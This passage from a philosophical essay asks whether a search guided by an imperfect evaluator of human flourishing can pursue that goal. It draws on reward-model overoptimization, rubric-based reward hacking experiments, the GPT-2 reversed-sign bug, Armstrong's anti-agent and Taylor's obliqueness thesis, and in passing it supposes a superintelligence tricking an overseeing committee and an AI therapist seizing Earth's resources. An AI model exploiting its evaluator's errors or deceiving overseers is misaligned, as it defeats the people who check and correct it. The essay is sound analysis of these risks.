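where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, searching harder doesn't help without more data, and may make the result worse.

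Because of the logarithm, further gains in accuracy require many more comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%, and doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. The formula fitted the experiments well, though a plain logarithm did about equally well for the smallest reward model. The theory behind it treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so learning that one answer is good gives no information about a similar one. Extra data might improve accuracy more where judgments carry over more readily between answers.

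A reward model's benchmark score also does not reliably show how it will perform under selection. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports on eight strong reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. Language models trained against them had results ranging only from 59.5 to 60.7, and the best result came from training against the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers an explanation, arguing that performance depends on the reward model's accuracy among the best answers rather than its average accuracy.

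Some developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks one by one. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to mention a drug's side effects. Like the flourishing index, a rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics in medicine and science by training a language model to satisfy them, using either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the grader's decisions. The table shows how often all three judged a criterion unmet when the grader had just begun to count it as satisfied.

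| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The weak grader often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, or one that only implied something the criterion required it to state. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often. This is good evidence that better evaluators are more reliable on outcomes picked by search.

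However, the strong grader did not make up for the rubrics' flaws. When judges compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when they compared overall quality without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for correctness or for things it should avoid. This is understandable, because it is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead someone.

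Other experiments found similar failures. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training score for medical answers kept rising and reached 72%, while the score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on clinical consultations raised the coverage of required points by 5 percentage points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28.

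*Rubric Dropout* leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts. Leaving criteria out can stop a model from relying too heavily on any one of them, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. To repair the rubric, someone or something has to recognise the fault.

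The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study recognised the faults once they no longer had to follow the rubric. But the trained model had not been optimised against those judges. If developers used the judges' overall verdicts as the training score, the model might learn to exploit their mistakes too. The judges were also language models. They agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but this doesn't establish that their overall verdicts were right.

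### Outcomes that nobody has rated

A search can select for an evaluator's errors even when every outcome resembles the rated examples. A separate problem arises when the search finds an outcome outside the range of those examples, as when the classifier trained on shoes and people is given a frozen brain.

Suppose raters compare cities whose residents have between 20 and 50 hours of free time a week, and consistently prefer those with more. An evaluator might learn that every extra hour makes a city better. That rule could be almost perfect for the rated cities, but the search may find a city where everyone has 110 free hours and nothing to do. Gao and colleagues describe the same failure with long answers. Length may be a sign of quality in the training data, but at some point extra length stops improving an answer. They think failures outside the training range explain most of the fall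 in gold scores, since normally distributed error alone would only slow the gains.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar point by dividing a reward into a true part and a spurious part. If the two are correlated in the rated data but not when the system is used, training can favour answers that score high on the spurious part, and can even lower the share of answers that people would accept.

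The search is also more likely to pick unfamiliar outcomes. Suppose it compares 990 familiar outcomes with 10 unfamiliar ones, and true values have the same distribution in both groups. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the familiar outcomes and 5 for the unfamiliar ones.

| Group | Expected score of its top outcome | Expected true value of that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 990 familiar outcomes | 3.6 | 2.9 |
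| 10 unfamiliar outcomes | 7.8 | 0.3 |

The search picks an unfamiliar outcome more than nine times in ten, even though only one outcome in a hundred is unfamiliar. If the evaluator had accurate estimates of the size of its errors, it could reduce each score in proportion to its unreliability, which is the usual statistical remedy for the optimizer's curse, and the search would then pick the familiar outcome. A more cautious design would not score unfamiliar outcomes.

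Both remedies require the evaluator to detect that an outcome is unfamiliar. Any future city will differ from past ones in many ways, most of which don't matter. Painting every house yellow would be new but harmless. A drug that removed the desire for company would matter more, yet it might leave most of the city's statistics unchanged. To identify which differences make past ratings unreliable, the evaluator needs some information about what matters to people. Refusing to score unfamiliar outcomes, like a rule against side effects, favours leaving things as they are.

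Alternatively, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests that an agent could keep updating its goal by asking its designer about uncertain outcomes as the search finds them. The designer then doesn't have to foresee every case. But this makes a person part of the evaluator again, and that person may be no better than the machine at judging what it would be like to live in such a city. The search may also have found a city that looks good to people for the same reason that the robot hand did.

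### How much accuracy is enough

An evaluator about as good as an average person, which is what Barnett hoped for, could be enough for an agent that compares a few ordinary plans, such as three routes to the hospital. So few plans are unlikely to include one that exploits a rare mistake by the evaluator.

Average accuracy alone doesn't show how well an evaluator will work in a long search, because an evaluator that does far better than another in an ordinary test can do far worse inside an agent. In the worked case, the evaluator would rank a random pair of outcomes correctly 75% of the time, and selection still achieved most of the possible gain. An evaluator that is perfect except for one outcome in a thousand, to which it gives an enormous, arbitrary score, would rank about 99.9% of random pairs correctly. But a search through 10,000 outcomes would almost certainly include some of those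 it misjudges, and the winner would be worth no more on average than an outcome picked at random.

Marklund and colleagues try to calculate how much an evaluator must know about what its designer wants in order to be safe under very strong search. Their main theorem assumes that the true value of each outcome is independent of the others. The number of bits of information that the evaluator contains about the true values must then be at least

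D / p

where *p* is the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable agent could bring it about. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the value that the agent would be expected to achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the threshold is 0.5 and that value is about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With *p* at one in a million, the evaluator needs at least 4 million bits, roughly the text of a novel. With *p* at one in a trillion, it needs about 500 gigabytes.

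Marklund and colleagues think the requirement is far larger. They suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case some were unattainable. But nobody has measured this, and the assumption of independence excludes most of what people rely on when they judge new cases. Someone who knows why one lonely city is bad already knows something about the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem in which judgments carry over perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. How far the requirement falls in practice depends on how broadly judgments carry over, which the theorem doesn't determine.

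They also show that, under a mild condition, using an evaluator with very little information about the true values can still be better than acting without any information, as long as the agent doesn't optimise too hard. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It supports using imperfect evaluators for modest tasks, though this means giving up whatever a stronger search might have found.

The two sides of the debate about language models therefore use different standards. Barnett asks whether an evaluator judges outcomes about as well as people do. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether it would still be right about the outcome that a superintelligent search ranked first. An evaluator could meet Barnett's standard and fail theirs, and the experiments with reward models and rubrics show this on a small scale. Larger reward models and stronger graders did better, so those experiments don't show that every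 evaluator must fail.

A defender of the orthogonality thesis doesn't need either standard to show that an agent can have a goal. An agent that fills a city with contented, lonely people because its evaluator scores them highly is pursuing something, perhaps with great skill. These failures show that it isn't pursuing the flourishing its designers intended, but not that it has no goal or that intelligence would lead it to correct the evaluator. Showing that someone could build an agent whose goal is flourishing itself takes more, because the agent's evaluator would have to remain accurate about the outcomes the agent's search selects.

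## Whether an evaluator must share the values it applies

An evaluator accurate enough to guide a long search would have to know a lot about what makes human lives go well. The objection to the agent built from parts also depends on the claim that nothing could apply this knowledge reliably without accepting the values to some degree. Yet people often seem able to apply standards well without holding them. A film classifier who finds swearing harmless can still tell which scenes will upset parents, and a con artist may know better than most people what makes someone seem trustworthy.

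### Using a word without endorsing it

Hare suggested that people can use an evaluative word in scare quotes to pick out what others would call rude or lewd without sharing the judgment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he used this idea against Philippa Foot, who argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. Hare compared "rude" with a contemptuous word for Germans. Someone who feels no contempt knows whom the word refers to, but will call them "Germans" instead.

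The word for Germans is an easy case because it already has a neutral equivalent. Williams was interested in harder cases, and imagined a very traditional society whose members use only thick concepts and never step back to ask whether these are good ways of judging people. He thought a sympathetic anthropologist could learn their language even if she couldn't say the same things in her own.

Allan Gibbard gives the example of "gopa", an invented word for such a concept, which applies to something the members admire. If "gopa" implies "good", an anthropologist who thinks gopa acts aren't good has to deny that they are gopa, and can use the word only in inverted commas. Williams rejected the implication because he thought "good" belongs to a kind of reflection this society doesn't practise. Either way, she may be able to tell which acts the members would call gopa. The dispute is about what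 she can truthfully say, which matters less for an evaluator that only has to return scores.

Moore (2006), in *Maxims and thick ethical concepts*, draws on Williams to reconstruct Kant's idea of a maxim, the principle on which a person acts. Moore calls the anthropologist's understanding a disengaged grasp of a concept. Someone with a disengaged grasp can recognise when the concept applies and understand what people mean by it. Someone with an engaged grasp is also prepared to use the concept herself in thinking about the world and deciding what to do. The film classifier has a disengaged grasp of "offensive", and the question is whether that kind of grasp would be enough for an evaluator of flourishing.

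Kirchin argues that a concept can be evaluative even when the speaker expresses nothing positive or negative. A critic might call a film's monster grotesque, for instance, without meaning it as praise or complaint. This suggests that even engaged speakers can evaluate something without approving or disapproving of it. But it doesn't follow that someone who never took a stance on anything could learn the concept.

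### Whether moral judgment must motivate

Internalists hold that someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have at least some motivation to do it, unless she is irrational or, say, severely depressed. Externalists think she could make the judgment without any motivation to act on it. They often point to the amoralist, an imaginary person who can tell right from wrong but doesn't care. Hare, an internalist, would not have counted the amoralist's verdicts as moral judgments, only as reports of what other people would call wrong.

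In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defends internalism by comparing an amoralist to a hypothetical woman, blind from birth, who wears a device that lets her feel through her skin what colour an object is. She uses colour words as reliably as anyone else, but it isn't obvious that she has the concept of red, because she has never seen it. Similarly, Smith thinks an amoralist's accuracy doesn't prove that she is making real moral judgments.

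An unmoved evaluator of flourishing would be much like the blind woman. If the internalists are right, its scores don't express value judgments, and if the externalists are right, perhaps they do. The search can use the scores either way, just as a painter could rely on the blind woman to pass the red paint. Internalism would therefore support the objection only if accurate scoring required real moral judgment. Smith stipulates that the woman's device works, but it is less clear that anything similar could work for flourishing, especially in unfamiliar cases.

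### Judging new cases from outside

Suppose the people of a remote village pride themselves on their hospitality, which has always meant taking in travellers for free. Then a website offers to send them paying guests, and they must decide whether accepting would be inhospitable.

Villagers who care about hospitality can ask why it matters. They may decide that payment spoils a welcome, or that a traveller mainly needs a bed and won't mind paying for one. An observer who sees nothing good in welcoming strangers has the same problem the anthropologist had when the new dance arrived. It is harder here because the villagers haven't decided yet, and their decision will depend partly on arguments they will have only because they care.

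Caring also affects what people notice. A father may see that his daughter has gone quiet at dinner, while a guest who knows just as much about children may not notice. An indifferent evaluator might know that a secret prison would ruin a city but have no reason to look for one.

A defender of disengaged grasp could reply that the observer can assume for the sake of argument that strangers deserve a welcome, and reason from there. Novelists do this for characters whose views they reject. A machine might use a subsystem that works through the villagers' reasons as if it accepted them and passes only its verdict to the rest of the agent. A critic could say that the subsystem now holds the value, and this may be right if a good enough imitation of caring is caring. But the value still wouldn't determine what the agent does, because the agent could count a favorable verdict either for or against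 a plan when searching for one.

An evaluator that has no interest in the outcome can still notice what matters if it has an interest in being accurate. The film classifier watches closely because it is her job to get the rating right. A designer could give the evaluator the goal of scoring outcomes correctly, which would give it a reason to search a forecast for hidden prisons. This goal also helps answer the claim that an evaluator that runs its own search needs some way to score its options. It could score each line of inquiry by how much it would improve the final verdict. Such an evaluator would be an agent with a goal, but its goal would be accuracy rather than flourishing.

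Caring can also make judgment worse. Villagers who hope to earn money from the website may be quick to conclude that hospitable people can charge. The argument from new cases seems to show that an evaluator needs to understand the reasons behind a standard as well as past verdicts. It doesn't show that the evaluator must care about those reasons. Both sides rely on imagined observers, though, and intuitions about anthropologists and novelists are weak evidence about machines.

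People might still have reason not to trust an accurate evaluator that doesn't share their values. Williams observed that someone can learn from an adviser that an act would be cowardly, but that few people would conclude that abortion is wrong because a qualified professor said so, if they couldn't follow the professor's argument. "Flourishing" seems closer to "wrong" than to "cowardly" here. Many people would want to know why the evaluator judged a city to be flourishing before they agreed to live there, whatever its record. This is a problem about authority, and an agent can pursue a goal even if no one accepts its authority.

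### A reversed sign

An accident at OpenAI shows, on a small scale, how a system can use information about what people like to produce what they dislike. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and GPT-2 then learned to write continuations that scored highly. With *x* for the passage and *y* for the continuation, the training signal was

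R(*x*, *y*) = r(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*))

Here r is the reward model's score, ρ is the original language model and π is the model in training. The second term is a penalty of strength β that keeps π close to ordinary language.

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They explain that this would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The penalty apparently ended up working in its normal direction, so that the model in effect maximised

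−r(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*))

The language model therefore wrote fluent text that the reward model scored as badly as possible. The instructions had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the language model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account and suggests a mechanism like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a bad run.

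This is an accidental case of the reversed column in the paperclip table. The reward model's information about what people found offensive was as useful for producing such text as for avoiding it. Ziegler and colleagues started the reward model and the writing model from the same language model but trained them as separate networks, so the bug could change what the writing model was trained to produce without removing anything from the reward model. Whatever a reward model's scores express, a favourable score for pleasant writing did not give the whole system a preference for it.

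However, this was one mistake and not a controlled experiment, and the continuations were only 24 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The evaluator was also crude. On four-way comparisons of sentiment, the researchers agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Recognising explicit text also takes much less understanding than recognising a good life. Someone who thinks that deep judgment requires caring could accept this account of the accident and still say that the reward model never judged anything deeply.

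The accident also reversed a standard rather than replacing it with an unrelated one. Training GPT-2 to write accurate tax advice would have required a new reward model, because changing the sign could not have supplied the necessary information. The evaluator contained only part of the goal. Labellers judged only the tone, while the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. If the bug had left the penalty working in the wrong direction, the result would probably have been nonsense rather than the opposite of a cheerful story.

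### The anti-agent

Armstrong describes a more capable version of the same reversal. An anti-agent's only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans. Vengeful people behave a little like this, and he suggests making the tendency much stronger. The anti-agent might continue after its enemy's death, ruining the country she loved because she would have wanted it to thrive.

If the enemy wanted people to flourish, her anti-agent would have to judge flourishing about as well as she could. It would also have to judge new cases, since she is no longer there to object. If a government proposed replacing the country's schools with private tutors, for example, the anti-agent would have to work out whether this would have pleased or appalled her. This is strong intuitive evidence that an agent can apply a standard in detail while working against it.

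The example of vengeful people and torturers is weaker evidence that an agent could apply the standard without having any values of its own. Vengeful people know what hurts because they have been hurt, and a torturer who felt no pain or fear might be less inventive. Even if all good judges of flourishing had to share some human feelings, they wouldn't need to share the goal of flourishing. An objector would then have to make the broader claim that only a mind with some values of its own can judge flourishing, and that claim leaves open what the mind does with its judgments.

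### When the construction would be circular

The agent built from parts is supposed to show that a highly capable agent can have any goal G. The argument is circular if it already assumes such an agent, but it does so only if every adequate evaluator for G must itself be an agent, have goal G, and be as capable as the whole. If an adequate evaluator can lack at least one of these features, the construction yields an agent that the argument did not assume.

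| Evaluator for goal G | Is it an agent? | Does it have goal G? | Is it as capable as the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed survey index | No | No | No |
| A human-level judge that aims at accuracy | Yes | No | No |
| Armstrong's human-level AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| A judge that must understand everything the oracle understands | Probably | Perhaps | Roughly |

Armstrong's human-level AI already has goal G, but the AI and the oracle together are far more capable than the AI alone. If G is flourishing, assuming that such an AI could exist is modest, because some people already want others to flourish. The construction doesn't explain how a mind comes to value flourishing, but the argument isn't circular.

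The case is harder when the oracle forecasts something the human-level AI can't understand. Suppose one plan leads to a city whose residents have joined their minds in a way no human-level intelligence could understand. For some goals this wouldn't matter. A person who knows only the rules for checkmate can use a chess program whose moves make no sense to her, because she can recognise checkmate when it happens. But if the goal is flourishing, the AI may have to judge the part it can't understand, because the residents live through it.

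The AI could ask the oracle whether anyone in the city suffers, whether they could leave, and whether they would choose the same life again. The oracle's answers are assumed to be accurate, but the AI has to think of the right questions, and words like "suffer" and "choose" may not apply clearly to joined minds. The AI could also ask what it would most object to if it understood everything, but as with the verdicts of wiser people, that question has an answer only if someone specifies how the AI's understanding should grow.

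It would be safer for the evaluator to reject any outcome it can't understand. The combined system would still be superintelligent at reaching the remaining outcomes, but its goal would be narrower, something like flourishing that a human-level judge can recognise. This may be what many people want. But if the intended goal covers every form of flourishing, including those beyond human understanding, the evaluator might need to be about as intelligent as the oracle, and might also need to have that goal itself. The construction would then depend on nearly everything it was meant to establish.

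Armstrong has a partial answer, since he also argues that an agent with goal G could set out to build a more intelligent agent with the same goal. If each step were small, no judge would have to assess an agent vastly more intelligent than itself, although small errors could accumulate. He also proposes having a large committee of human-level AIs, all dedicated to G, check a superintelligence's actions. He acknowledges that this fails if the superintelligence can trick or seduce any such committee. An accurate oracle wouldn't lie to the committee, but its members could still miss something important they didn't know to ask about.

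A circular argument can have a true conclusion. According to Armstrong, anyone who claims that no efficient agent could have goal G must accept, among other things, that a human society with plenty of resources and a strong desire to achieve G could not do so, since he counts the society itself as a kind of agent. They must also accept that a society would fail to design an efficient agent with goal G even with a million years and every incentive. Both claims are implausible when G is flourishing, which people have pursued with at least some success.

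### What the thesis does and doesn't require

The basic orthogonality thesis is an existence claim. It allows each goal to have a different evaluator, with no limit on how much that evaluator must know. It is easy to confuse this with the claim that one evaluator would work for every goal.

Armstrong distinguishes agents that could exist in theory from agents that humans could build. For the second kind, he says his arguments make the orthogonality thesis more likely but don't prove it, and he falls back on the weaker claim that high intelligence places extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. If an evaluator had to share our values, that would fit easily with the claim about what could exist in theory, but less easily with the idea that designers could build the intelligent part first and choose the goal afterwards.

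Yudkowsky's strong form, which says that a goal adds no difficulty beyond its own tractability, is harder to test. Suppose only a mind that cared about people could judge whether they were flourishing. A defender could attribute this difficulty to the goal itself, while a critic could attribute it to combining the goal with intelligence. Unless the two can be told apart, the strong form risks being true by definition. Yudkowsky's story about payment suggests a test. If experts who were paid for accuracy but indifferent to flourishing could judge it as well as people who cared, the task would not require caring. If they reliably did worse, however much they were paid, that would count against the strong form for this goal.

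The thesis is not a prediction about which goals AI systems will have. Armstrong notes that the first such systems will come from particular teams using particular methods, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. Designers might also install a goal exactly and later realise they had wanted something else. He thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals. Someone could accept this warning and still think some goals are much more natural for intelligent systems than others.

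### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, holds a view of this kind, which she calls the obliqueness thesis. She rejects the idea that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases, but she also rejects Yudkowsky's strong form. On her reading, the strong form implies roughly that

complexity of the agent ≈ complexity of its intelligence + complexity of its goal + a constant

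where complexity is the length of the code. She thinks that real agents don't divide up this way. Much of what they value changes as they think more, without settling on one answer. An animal that can't do mathematics, for example, won't value an elegant proof as a mathematician does.

One of her arguments is that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Take an agent that thinks rain and sunshine equally likely. A second agent thinks rain twice as likely as sunshine, but attaches half as much value to everything that happens in the rain. If an action is worth *r* to the first agent in rain and *s* in sunshine, the two agents' totals are

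First agent: ½*r* + ½*s*

Second agent: ⅔ × ½*r* + ⅓*s* = ⅓(*r* + *s*)

The second total is always two-thirds of the first, so both agents rank every action the same way, and nobody could tell them apart by such choices. Taylor infers that if beliefs depend on intelligence, values probably do too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, and it does seem weak against an agent built from labelled parts. An engineer can compare the predictor's forecasts with the weather and would find that the second agent is wrong about how often it rains.

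Taylor's argument from changing ontologies is more serious. An ontology is the set of things a theory says exist, and an evaluator's standard has to refer to things in the predictor's ontology. As the predictor improves, it may replace those things with others. Relativity, for example, revised the terms physicists used to describe the world, and the old terms don't correspond exactly to the new ones. Taylor suggests that paperclips are most natural as a category at about human intelligence, and that an agent with a much deeper understanding of reality would have to stretch the concept to keep using it. She knows of no satisfactory general method for carrying values across such changes, and says she would change her mind if someone found one.

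This matters for the agent built from parts, whose flourishing evaluator could have a short description because it used concepts from the predictor's world model. If a better predictor dropped or redefined those concepts, the designer could not simply keep the old evaluator. Someone would have to decide what counted as a person, a life or a friendship in the new terms, which is another value judgment. A defender can reply that better theories often keep the old categories as useful approximations, and that people who learn quantum physics can still tell whether their children are happy. This reply is more reassuring about small changes than about the joined minds.

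Taylor also observes that people who think more about ethics tend to notice similarities between cases and revise their values to fit, as readers of Peter Singer sometimes do. People may do this because they already care about being consistent and having good reasons. The observation doesn't clearly apply to a paperclip maximiser, which would gain no paperclips by revising its goal.

Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is 3 degrees, where 90 would mean complete independence, though she admits that it's unclear what the number measures. Her view is mostly compatible with the existence claim, since she accepts that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible. She mainly disputes the expectation that designers will be able to keep an evaluator fixed while everything around it becomes more intelligent.

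### Flourishing as a way of acting

Peli Grietzer objects to scoring outcomes for flourishing at all. In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), he argues that flourishing consists largely in rational activity, such as doing mathematics or being a friend, and that people engaged in it aren't pursuing a separate goal. A good mathematician promotes mathematics by doing it well, rather than by choosing between proofs, bribes and propaganda according to which would produce the most good mathematics in the long run. Grietzer sees a "type mismatch" between this kind of reasoning and an agent that ranks final results.

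He proposes a decision rule for virtues such as kindness. The agent scores each possible act on how kind it is and on how much kindness the agent's future acts are likely to contain, then adds the two scores. The second score has a lower maximum. Suppose the first runs from 0 to 10 and the second from 0 to 3. A cruel act that would make the agent much kinder later might get 1 + 3 = 4, which is less than an ordinary kind act's 8 + 0 = 8. A slightly less kind act with the same later benefit as the cruel one could get 7 + 3 = 10 and be chosen. The agent would accept small sacrifices of present kindness for the sake of future kindness, but would refuse large ones.

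This is still a scoring rule, and the construction can accommodate it if outcomes include the agent's own actions and their order. Grietzer concedes in his notes that one can describe such an agent as maximising expected utility, although he thinks the utility function would look unnatural. His argument therefore doesn't refute the existence claim, but it does count against an evaluator that looks only at the state of a city at the end of a plan. Two plans could lead to identical cities, one through persuasion and the other through blackmail, and an evaluator of flourishing would have to distinguish them.

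Grietzer also doubts that every comparison an evaluator would have to make has an answer. A philosopher can judge whether a piece of work would improve philosophy. But Grietzer thinks it would be arbitrary to say whether a universe containing a thousand separate copies of classical Greek philosophy is better than one containing a single longer tradition, because the idea of philosophical excellence developed to guide people who are doing philosophy. If he is right, no amount of knowledge would supply scores for such cases. The agent could still pursue philosophy where comparisons made sense, but its designer would have to invent the remaining scores or leave them blank.

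Grietzer also argues that acting well in order to promote acting well is a natural and stable pattern for AI systems too, because success reinforces the behaviour that produced it. A reader of the essay on The Gradient's newsletter liked the formula but was not persuaded that it is natural for AI. *Aligning to Virtues*, which is sympathetic to a similar approach, acknowledges that virtues leave an AI more leeway in how it decides, so developers would find it harder to tell whether training had worked. Grietzer himself raises the case of an AI marriage therapist on Mars that harvests the Earth for computing power to help one couple. He answers that the therapist needs general virtues, such as kindness and honesty, to govern everything it does.

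Something must then judge whether an act is kind. Grietzer suggests starting with a reward model, probably based on a language model, that rates actions for kindness. Developers would train an agent on its ratings, then build a better reward model from that agent if human experts agreed it had a better grasp of the concept. This evaluator would come to share the value it applies, because it would be built from an agent trained to act on that value. The design might produce a better judge of new cases if engaged grasp has an advantage. But the agent and its evaluator would probably share many mistakes about kindness, and the experts would have to catch them.
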